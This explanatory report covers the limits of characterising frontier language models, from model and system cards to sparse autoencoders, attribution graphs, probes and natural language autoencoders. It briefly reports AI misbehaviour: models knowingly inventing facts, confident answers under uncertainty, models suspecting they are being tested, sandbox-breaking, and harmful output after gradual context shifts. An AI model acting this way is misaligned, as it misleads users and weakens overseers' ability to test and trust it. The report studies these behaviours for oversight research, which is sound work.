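# Why frontier AI models cannot yet be fully characterised, and what model cards can honestly disclose

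## What would it mean to characterise a model fully, and what is a model card for?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most current ones are large language models, programs that read and write text and are used to draft letters, write software, look up facts and carry out long tasks with little supervision. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases one, it usually publishes a document describing the model's intended uses, test results and limitations. The short form is called a model card. The long form, which frontier developers now publish, is called a system card and also covers the safeguards around the model and the developer's assessment of its risks.

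Characterising a model means giving a justified account of what it does, can do and tends to do, and of the mechanisms that produce this. No developer has a complete account of a frontier model, even though developers build these models and can inspect every number in them.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every vector from its old value and from the vectors of other tokens, so that the vector for "bank" comes out differently in a text about rivers and in a text about loans. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. From the activations of the last layer the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this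 token comes next. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, this gives

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

A model therefore assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the same question can bring different answers on two occasions.

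The parameters are the numbers that determine how each layer recomputes the activations. The parameters stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the activations change. Kimi K3, the largest frontier model that anyone could download as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Nobody chooses these values by hand. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token over a vast body of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens more probable. In post-training, the developer adjusts the parameters further to favour the kinds of answer an assistant should give, often with human preferences as the guide. Engineers write the layer structure, the training program and the scoring rule, and they select the data, but they don't write the rules by which the finished model answers a question, so no line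 of code shows how it handles footnotes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training as "aimed at" an assistant whose behaviour fits a published set of values. Developers have to test the model after training to learn how close it came to that aim. Anthropic reports finding a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently although it was unsure.

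### Three meanings of full characterisation

Suppose a librarian wants to know whether a model will ever cite an article that does not exist. Pretraining roughly explains why a model might do this, since a made-up reference with a likely author, journal and year is a very plausible way to continue a scholarly sentence. But the librarian could be asking for a prediction, a guarantee or an explanation, and these are different requests.

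A prediction would give, for each prompt, whether the answer will contain an invented citation or how probable that is. In one sense the developer already has this, because the model's parameters fix P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each answer *y* to each prompt *x*. But the only general way to find out what the model does with a prompt is to run it on that prompt, and there are far too many prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just twenty tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but real prompts are also much longer, and they include the whole conversation up to that point. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reports that Anthropic researchers argued in November 2026 that tests with single prompts may not reveal how models behave in real situations. Kumari notes that a model may respond properly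 at first, then give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context.

A guarantee is a universal claim, such as "this model never invents a citation". If *B* is the set of answers that contain an invented citation, the claim is that P(*y* in *B* | *x*) is zero, or below some very small number, for every prompt *x* in a set *X*. The strength of the claim depends on *X*, which may contain every possible prompt or only those that readers bring to one library's help desk. A run of clean tests does not prove the claim, since a single counterexample would still refute it.

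It is sometimes possible to guarantee something about a system's output without being able to predict that output. The library could accept only catalogue numbers from the model and have an ordinary program print the reference for each number. As long as the catalogue is sound, readers would never see an invented citation, although nobody could predict which references they would get. But the guarantee would come from the program and the catalogue, and the model could be as unreliable as before.

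Developers tend not to claim that a model will never behave in a certain way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the company's models have undetected severe misalignment, meaning dispositions seriously at odds with what the developer intended. It concludes that such misalignment across all contexts is "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims, two of which go no further than "somewhat unlikely". This is a judgement of probability based on several lines of evidence, not a proof that covers every input.

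The librarian might also want an explanation of what happens inside the model when it invents a citation. Perhaps the model fails to recall a real reference and generates a likely one instead, or perhaps some internal state marks the reference as made up and the model outputs it anyway. The output would look the same in both cases, but the repairs would probably differ. A good explanation would also be causal, identifying a part of the computation that an engineer could change to stop the invented citations.

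Success at one of these tasks only partly carries over to the others. A table of the model's answers to every possible prompt, with their probabilities, would be enough to predict its outputs and, after a very long search, to check any universal claim about them, but it would not explain any of them. Someone who had correctly explained one invented citation would still have to find out whether other mechanisms produce other invented citations.

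### Capability, propensity and the evidence for them

A model's capability is what it can do when someone pushes it, and its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. A model that can forge a convincing bibliography on request may seldom do so when a student asks for sources in good faith. Testing capability requires elicitation, the effort to bring out the most that the model can do, and testers who make too little effort will underestimate the model's capability. A test of propensity should instead resemble ordinary use, so that the model behaves as it usually does.

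Anthropic's tests on influence campaigns illustrate why a developer needs both. To measure capability, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5, which has no safeguards, and found it well below the level needed to run such a campaign autonomously. The fully trained version refused the tasks. If Anthropic had tested only that version, it would have learned that the model refuses, but very little about what someone could get from it by bypassing the refusal. Such results also don't carry over safely from one model to the next. In its risk report, Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

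Black-box evidence about a model comes from its inputs and outputs alone, which are all a customer has. White-box evidence comes from the parameters and activations, which are available to the developer and, if the developer publishes the parameters, to everyone. Researchers can estimate capability and propensity from black-box evidence, but they eventually need white-box evidence to support a claim about mechanism. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour, has so far explained only parts of what large models do.

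Anthropic has published some evidence of both kinds about invented facts, which are closely related to invented citations. The black-box evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that tests models on questions from 41 topics without web search. Graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but that its rate of hallucinations (confident false statements) was also 6% higher. Both can rise together because a model may answer more often where it used to abstain. The librarian therefore can't assume that the more accurate model invents less. She also can't tell from these results how either model would do on her readers' questions or with a search tool.

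The white-box evidence comes from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. Anthropic gave this tool to an automated investigator and had it look for places where Opus 5's internal state did not match what the model wrote. The investigator repeatedly found cases where the model was inventing facts while its activations represented the content as a fabrication. If that is right, at least some inventions are more than failures of recall. However, the activations came from a version of the model saved partway through training, and the investigator worked on transcripts that other monitors had already flagged as concerning. Those transcripts are a reasonable place to look for problems, but they can't be used to estimate how often the released model does this.

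### From model cards to system cards

Model cards date from a time when most deployed machine learning models performed one task. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one-to-two-page record with each trained model. They were concerned that systematic errors came to light only after release. They cite Joy Buolamwini, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face and later showed, with other researchers, that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The electronics industry already had datasheets that characterise a component under different test conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted something similar for models, with results broken down by group.

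They proposed nine sections, and filled them in for two models. One was a classifier that detects smiles in photographs:

| Section | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 1, from 2018; a convolutional neural network by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto |
| Intended use | Fun applications such as cartoon smiles on photographs; unsuitable for judging emotions |
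| Factors | Results by age group and gender; race, skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
| Metrics | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group and combination of groups |
| Ethical considerations | All faces belong to public figures |
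| Caveats and recommendations | No data on race or skin type; only two gender classes |

The card works because the model is so limited. A smile detector can be wrong in two ways: it can report a smile that is not there, or miss one that is. Four rates measure these errors in different ways, and Mitchell and colleagues could calculate all of them for each group. The results give buyers information they can act on. For instance, the classifier was wrong much more often when it labelled an older man as smiling than when it labelled someone from another group as smiling.

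The card for their other example, a classifier that scores comments for toxicity, already had gaps. The training data were proprietary, so the card only outlines them. The test comments came from templates and, according to the caveats, cover "only a small set of very specific comments". The results also changed greatly between versions 1 and 5, which is why Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release.

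They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise model cards enough to prevent misleading results, and wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who make it. They told developers who could not determine the likelihood or size of some risks to note that these risks had been considered but "remain unknown".

General-purpose models fit the template badly. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the template's guidance predates such models. The template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments, and it does not require the developer to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a way of prompting and a metric. That last omission matters more for a language model, whose score can vary significantly with the wording of the prompt, than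 for a smile detector, which takes a photograph and no instructions.

Developers responded with longer documents, which they often called system cards. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, an essay on the genre, groups the safety documents for OpenAI's models from GPT-4 onwards with Anthropic's system cards for Claude. The name refers to a system because people rarely use a bare model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in the next version, when Fable blocks a request as too risky in cybersecurity or biology, a different model replies to the user. An account of Fable's parameters alone would therefore not be enough to determine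 what that user sees.

In practice, people use "model card" and "system card" loosely. The list of corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a change from "model card" to "system card" on page 13, but a few lines later the company still refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card".

Model cards have grown much longer. The table of contents for the Opus 5 card runs to page 193, and the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong whose writer admits to skipping parts of the card. Documents of this size are also hard to get right. Anthropic issued corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, including to several figures that bore the wrong model's name. OpenAI publishes *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) as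 both a PDF and a website, with separate pages on topics including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), mental health, hallucinations and deception of users. Anthropic still uses something like the old format alongside the long one, posting a summary table for each model on its Transparency Hub with the model's description, acceptable uses, release date and training method.

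Longer model cards have not made models easy to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) observe in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test different things, and that even two developers who report the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings.

The greater difficulty is listing the model's properties and limits, which a card of any length requires. The developer of a frontier model can fill in the release date and benchmark scores, but "intended use" covers most of what people do with text. The "factors" section should name whatever makes performance vary. For a smile detector, that meant things like age and lighting, but for a language model it could be almost any feature of a conversation. Even the test results may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Help Net Security reports that the 5.2 models said they suspected they were being tested more often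 than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The template by Mitchell and colleagues covers risks that "remain unknown" in one sentence, under ethical considerations, but a frontier developer would have unknowns to report under nearly every heading.

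## How much of a large model do features and circuits explain?

An engineer who wants to explain why a model invented a citation can record every activation the model computed while writing it, but the activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers. The obvious approach is to label each neuron, a unit in a layer that outputs one number for each token. If each neuron responded to one concept, the engineer could tell from the active neurons which concepts the model was using.

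Neurons in language models seldom respond to only one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Because of them, much of mechanistic interpretability has turned from neurons to features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, and to circuits, which are chains of features that lead from a prompt to an output.

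### Why neurons respond to unrelated concepts

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. An activation of *d* numbers has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of mechanistic interpretability, states the hypothesis as *m* ≫ *d*, meaning that the number of features *m* is much larger than the number of dimensions *d*, so the model has to use directions that partly overlap.

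Suppose, for example, that a layer with two neurons has to represent three topics, and training has given footnotes the direction (1, 0), rivers (−0.5, 0.87) and chess (−0.5, −0.87), so that the directions are 120 degrees apart. We measure how strongly a topic is present by multiplying the activation by the topic's direction, number by number, and adding the products. A text about footnotes alone has the activation (1, 0), which gives 1 for footnotes and −0.5 for rivers and for chess. Setting negative results to zero leaves only footnotes, the right topic. But the first neuron responds to all three topics and the second to two, so neither has a single meaning.

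The scheme works less well when topics occur together. A text about footnotes and rivers has the activation (0.5, 0.87), and each topic now measures 0.5 instead of 1. If all three topics are present, the directions cancel out to (0, 0) and nothing can be recovered. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible features are present at once. Most concepts meet this condition because they are absent from most sentences, as chess is. Real activations also have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many directions that overlap only slightly.

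Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and found that polysemantic neurons formed much as they do in real models. They expected superposition to occur in large models too, but were much less certain about the geometric patterns they had found. Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that a network's random starting weights can produce them even when it has more neurons than features.

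### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo superposition. They run the model on a large body of text, record its activations at one layer and, without changing the model, train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.

The encoder turns an activation *a* into a code *z* with one number for each dictionary entry:

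*z* = ReLU(*Ea* + *b*).

*E* is a table of learned numbers and *b* a list of learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number by zero, so most entries of *z* should end up as zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the dictionary directions, the columns of *D*, each multiplied by its strength in the code:

*â* = *Dz* + *c*,

where *c* is another list of learned offsets. If every direction has length 1, the loss that training tries to reduce is

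loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ).

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths in the code, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Take the three topics again, with all offsets at zero and an encoder that measures each topic as described above. Suppose the activation is (2, 0.3):

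| Dictionary entry | Direction | Result before ReLU | Strength in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnotes | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Rivers | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.74 | 0 |
| Chess | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1.26 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). This omits the 0.3, so the reconstruction error is 0.3² = 0.09. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the loss is 0.29. Training repeats this for billions of tokens and adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to reduce the average loss.

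The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If the SAE put the strength of footnotes at 1.95 instead of 2, the loss would fall to 0.2875, even though the copy would be worse. To avoid this shrinkage, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty, kept the *k* largest strengths for each token and set the rest to zero.

Neither version of the loss has a term for meaning. Researchers name the dictionary entries after training by looking at the texts that activate them, and they usually call every entry a feature, even if no one has made sense of it.

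### How complete the dictionaries were in 2024

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. One feature responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and tourist attractions. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

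Researchers often measure completeness as the share of variance explained. This compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary around their average:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*a* − *â*‖²) / (average of ‖*a* − mean activation‖²).

All three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. About 65% of the largest SAE's 34 million features were "dead", meaning they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

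The share of variance explained does not measure how much the missing part matters, since a small difference in an activation can change the model's answer. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore measured the effect on the model's predictions. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's copy in place of the real activation. They measured prediction by GPT-4's loss, the average of −log P(correct next token), which is lower when the model predicts better.

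Earlier work had scored such results on a scale from a model whose activations at that layer are all set to zero (0%) to the original model (100%). With invented numbers, if the original has a loss of 2, the zeroed model 12 and the model with the SAE 2.18, the SAE has recovered (12 − 2.18) / (12 − 2) = 98.2% of the loss. The real SAE also scored 98.2%, but Gao and colleagues pointed out that setting everything to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor copy scores high. They preferred to estimate the computing power needed to train a model with the same loss from scratch, which was 10% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4.

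The 10% figure shows that the SAE, applied at a single layer, left out something GPT-4 was using. It does not mean that 10% of GPT-4 has been explained or that 90% of its ability was lost. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute.

Even a perfect reconstruction of a model's activations would not necessarily explain the model. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every possible activation, and so rebuild each one from a single feature without revealing any structure. The labels given to features can also be too broad. The same paper describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" scored well in an automated test because the test gave too little weight to all the other uses of "stop" on which the feature stays inactive.

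### What the dictionaries leave out

If the missing part of an activation consisted only of rare concepts, a larger dictionary should eventually cover it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how far this is true for three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama family. For each token, they subtracted the SAE's copy from the activation to get an error vector. They then fitted a linear map (a fixed table of multipliers) to predict that error from the activation alone.

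About half of the error vector was predictable, with results for individual SAEs between 15% and 72%, whereas random noise should not be predictable. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries were picking up features that smaller ones had missed. But in the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across SAEs of very different sizes with the same number of active features. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this unpredictable part, the resulting features were harder to interpret.

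Engels and colleagues conclude that the remainder probably contains fewer undiscovered features of the usual kind. Gao and colleagues had similarly found on GPT-4 that their formula for how error falls with dictionary size fitted much better when it included a constant error that remains at any size. Both results rest on extrapolating from the sizes tested, and a different kind of dictionary might do better. The remainder may exist because some concepts aren't represented as single directions. Engels and colleagues cite earlier evidence of circular representations, which need at least two dimensions, in Mistral and Llama models.

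The missing information can matter in practice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help detect users with harmful intent. They compared a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, with classifiers that used SAE features. They trained all of these on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks. The harder test used other datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and included harmful-looking prompts with a harmless task, such as repeating the text in capitals.

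The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One using about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's copies instead of the real activations, it did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

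This result comes from one task on one model, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the failure would not be due to a flaw in the SAE. They gave more weight to the number of negative results from different groups, and decided to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They still recommend SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour, because in their own project SAE features quickly revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as closing brackets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could match them at detecting such flaws too, but did not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

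### From features to attribution graphs

A list of the features active at one layer does not show what produced them. An attribution graph is meant to show this for a single prompt, by tracing which features influenced which others and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's current method.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which uses neurons to process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to replace the MLPs. An SAE reconstructs the activation it reads, whereas the transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, using only a few active features. Each feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and all later ones.

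Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which computes with features instead of polysemantic neurons but only roughly matches the original. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. This was a fairly demanding test, because Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts where the original's top prediction was wrong or had a probability above 80%. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features (30 million).

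To study a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model in two ways. They calculate the error that the transcoder makes at each layer and token and add it back in. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. They also freeze attention, which means that the replacement model uses the original model's pattern of which tokens draw on which others instead of computing its own. The corrected model's output matches the original's exactly on this prompt only because of these corrections.

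With attention and a few other quantities frozen, the influence of one feature on another becomes simple arithmetic. It is the strength of the earlier feature times a weight:

influence of *s* on *t* = strength of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*.

A feature is active if the sum of all the influences on it exceeds a threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these influences, or connections. An algorithm removes the least important ones, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group related features by hand.

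### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

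The graph contained both an indirect path from Dallas to Austin and a more direct one. In the indirect path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the name of some capital. This group and the Texas features together promoted "Austin".

All this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself. They had fixed the feature labels and groups beforehand. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the group for naming a capital weakened and the Texas features hardly changed.

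In a further test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku used an intermediate representation of the state on this prompt, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California. The test does not measure how much each of the two paths contributed to the original answer.

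### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present this as a rough figure, and it depends on what they found satisfying. Their published examples are all successes, and even these describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Circuit analysis is also slow. Anthropic estimated that it takes a person a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, a thousand such prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Models now often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

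Many of the failures come from how the method works. Because attention is frozen, the graph leaves out why the model drew on one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that mark the correct option, but did not show how the model performed the main step, recognising 1945 as correct.

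Error nodes can hide just as much. One prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. One would expect a transcoder trained on ordinary text to do badly on unusual prompts like this, which a safety team would especially want to understand.

The graphs normally include only active features, but sometimes what matters is that a feature is inactive. This is relevant to the librarian's invented citations. In Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name or a question. To explain why the model made something up, an engineer would have to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The graph would not include them, so the engineer would first have to suspect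 that they were involved. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

Features can also be narrower than the concept an engineer is looking for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features. Features can also be mislabelled, even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature on every two-digit sum. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at text examples, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

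Interventions reveal some of these errors, but mostly at a coarse level. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The two models diverged over further layers. A transcoder can also reproduce a model's activations without using the same mechanism, and there may not always be a single correct account of that mechanism.

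### Where the field stands in 2026

Other groups have since taken up attribution graphs. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for drawing them on popular models with public parameters, so outsiders can test the method on at least those models without a developer's permission. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode replicated and extended the method.

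The completeness figures for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024 and 2025. None of these models is still at the frontier, so the figures are not estimates for a frontier model of late 2026. Larger dictionaries and better training may well have raised the share that researchers can explain. But Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so the methods have to improve just to maintain the same completeness as models grow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes only the moderate claim, as of November 2026, that many features have a much clearer meaning than individual neurons and that interventions have shown some of them to influence behaviour.

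Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by training models that are easier to analyse. In an ordinary, dense model, nearly every parameter is nonzero, and each neuron connects to many others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025) describes language models trained so that most parameters are exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which an engineer can trace one by one.

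To compare sparse and dense models, the OpenAI team chose several simple tasks and removed parts of each model until only the smallest circuit that could still do the task was left. The circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. When the team instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. This is better evidence than most attribution graphs offer, because the circuit is part of the model itself and not of a replacement model.

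*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) applies the approach to single parameters. A parameter of zero does nothing, so it needs no explanation. A substantial fraction of the remaining parameters could also be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. The models in the study were small. One wrote code and another wrote simple stories. Pythia-70m, a dense model used for comparison, has about 70 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has 40,000 times as many.

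Weight-sparse training does not explain existing frontier models. The OpenAI team's possible solution is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges", linear maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. A mixture of sparse and dense layers can then still produce good predictions. If this worked at scale, engineers could study a circuit in the sparse model and test it in the dense one. They would still have to show that the dense model computes its answer in the same way.

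### What a developer can claim from a graph

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" because they show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, but not necessarily in others. Anthropic can claim from the Dallas experiments that Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" on that prompt partly by way of Texas. To claim that Haiku generally answers geography questions in two steps, Anthropic would need to test many more prompts, chosen without regard to whether the method works on them. The quarter of prompts that give a satisfying graph aren't representative of the rest, because the method fails more often where attention matters or the text is unusual.

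Negative findings are even weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues examined rhyming couplets written by Haiku and, in about half of them, found features for the planned rhyme word that were active before the line began. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, and the graph looks the same either way. So a developer who finds no signs of deception in a graph has only limited evidence that the model was not deceptive on that prompt.

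Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into their existence, since a model can know about lies without telling them. For example, a model needs some representation of lying to summarise a detective novel. To show that such a feature contributes to a false statement, researchers would have to find it active when the model makes the statement, change it, and observe a different answer.

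## Can a model's internal states be read well enough to find a hidden problem?

An attribution graph helps an engineer explain an answer that already looks odd. An auditor searching for a hidden problem may not know what it is or which answers it affects, so she needs a tool that she can run on many transcripts and whose output she can read quickly. One option is a probe, which tests activations for a single property chosen in advance. Another is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic used to reach its finding about invented facts in Opus 5. An NLA turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, which might mention something nobody had thought to test for.

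### What a linear probe measures

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a paper on activation explanations, defines a probe as a freshly fitted linear decoder. "Linear" means that the probe only multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For an activation *a*, weights *w* and an offset *b*, a typical probe computes

P(property present) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

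The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose a probe for invented citations has the weights (1.5, −0.5) and the offset −1. For the activation (2, 1), the weighted sum plus the offset is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The probe's estimated probability of an invented citation is therefore σ(1.5), or about 82%.

To get labelled examples for training the probe, researchers could ask the model for several thousand references, look each one up in a catalogue, and record whether it was found, along with the activation at the end of the reference. An algorithm then adjusts *w* and *b*, leaving the model unchanged, until real references get probabilities near 0 and invented ones near 1. The probe may learn a difference between the two groups other than whether the references are real. If most of the invented references were to medical journals, for example, a probe that only detected medical topics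 would score well. Researchers therefore test probes on examples unlike the training data, as Google DeepMind's team did with its probe for harmful intent.

Researchers rarely have labelled examples of a hidden problem. To train a probe for deception, they need activations from a model that is deceiving someone, and an easy way to get these is to instruct a model to lie. But they can't be sure that unprompted deception would produce the same pattern of activations.

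A false positive is an alarm when the property is absent. When the property is rare, false positives can far outnumber correct alarms. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an invented citation, and the probe flags 90% of those answers and 1% of the others. Out of a million answers, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 bad ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. Some false alarms might come from harmless text on the same subject, such as an essay about forged references. The librarian can check each alarm in her catalogue, but auditors have no similar record of a model's hidden intentions, so they would struggle even to count the false positives.

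### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Anthropic's version of the method. It uses three copies of the model being studied. One copy, the target, stays fixed and supplies the activations. The second, the activation verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The third, the activation reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to reproduce the original activation.

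The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token's vector. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into the estimate.

An ordinary copy of the model writes nonsense when given such an activation, because it has never received one as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Opus 4.5 sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the target's internal state.

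The two models then train together. For an activation *h*, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each into an estimate *ĥ*. Training makes the descriptions with the smallest error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² more probable and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. No one grades the descriptions for truth at any stage.

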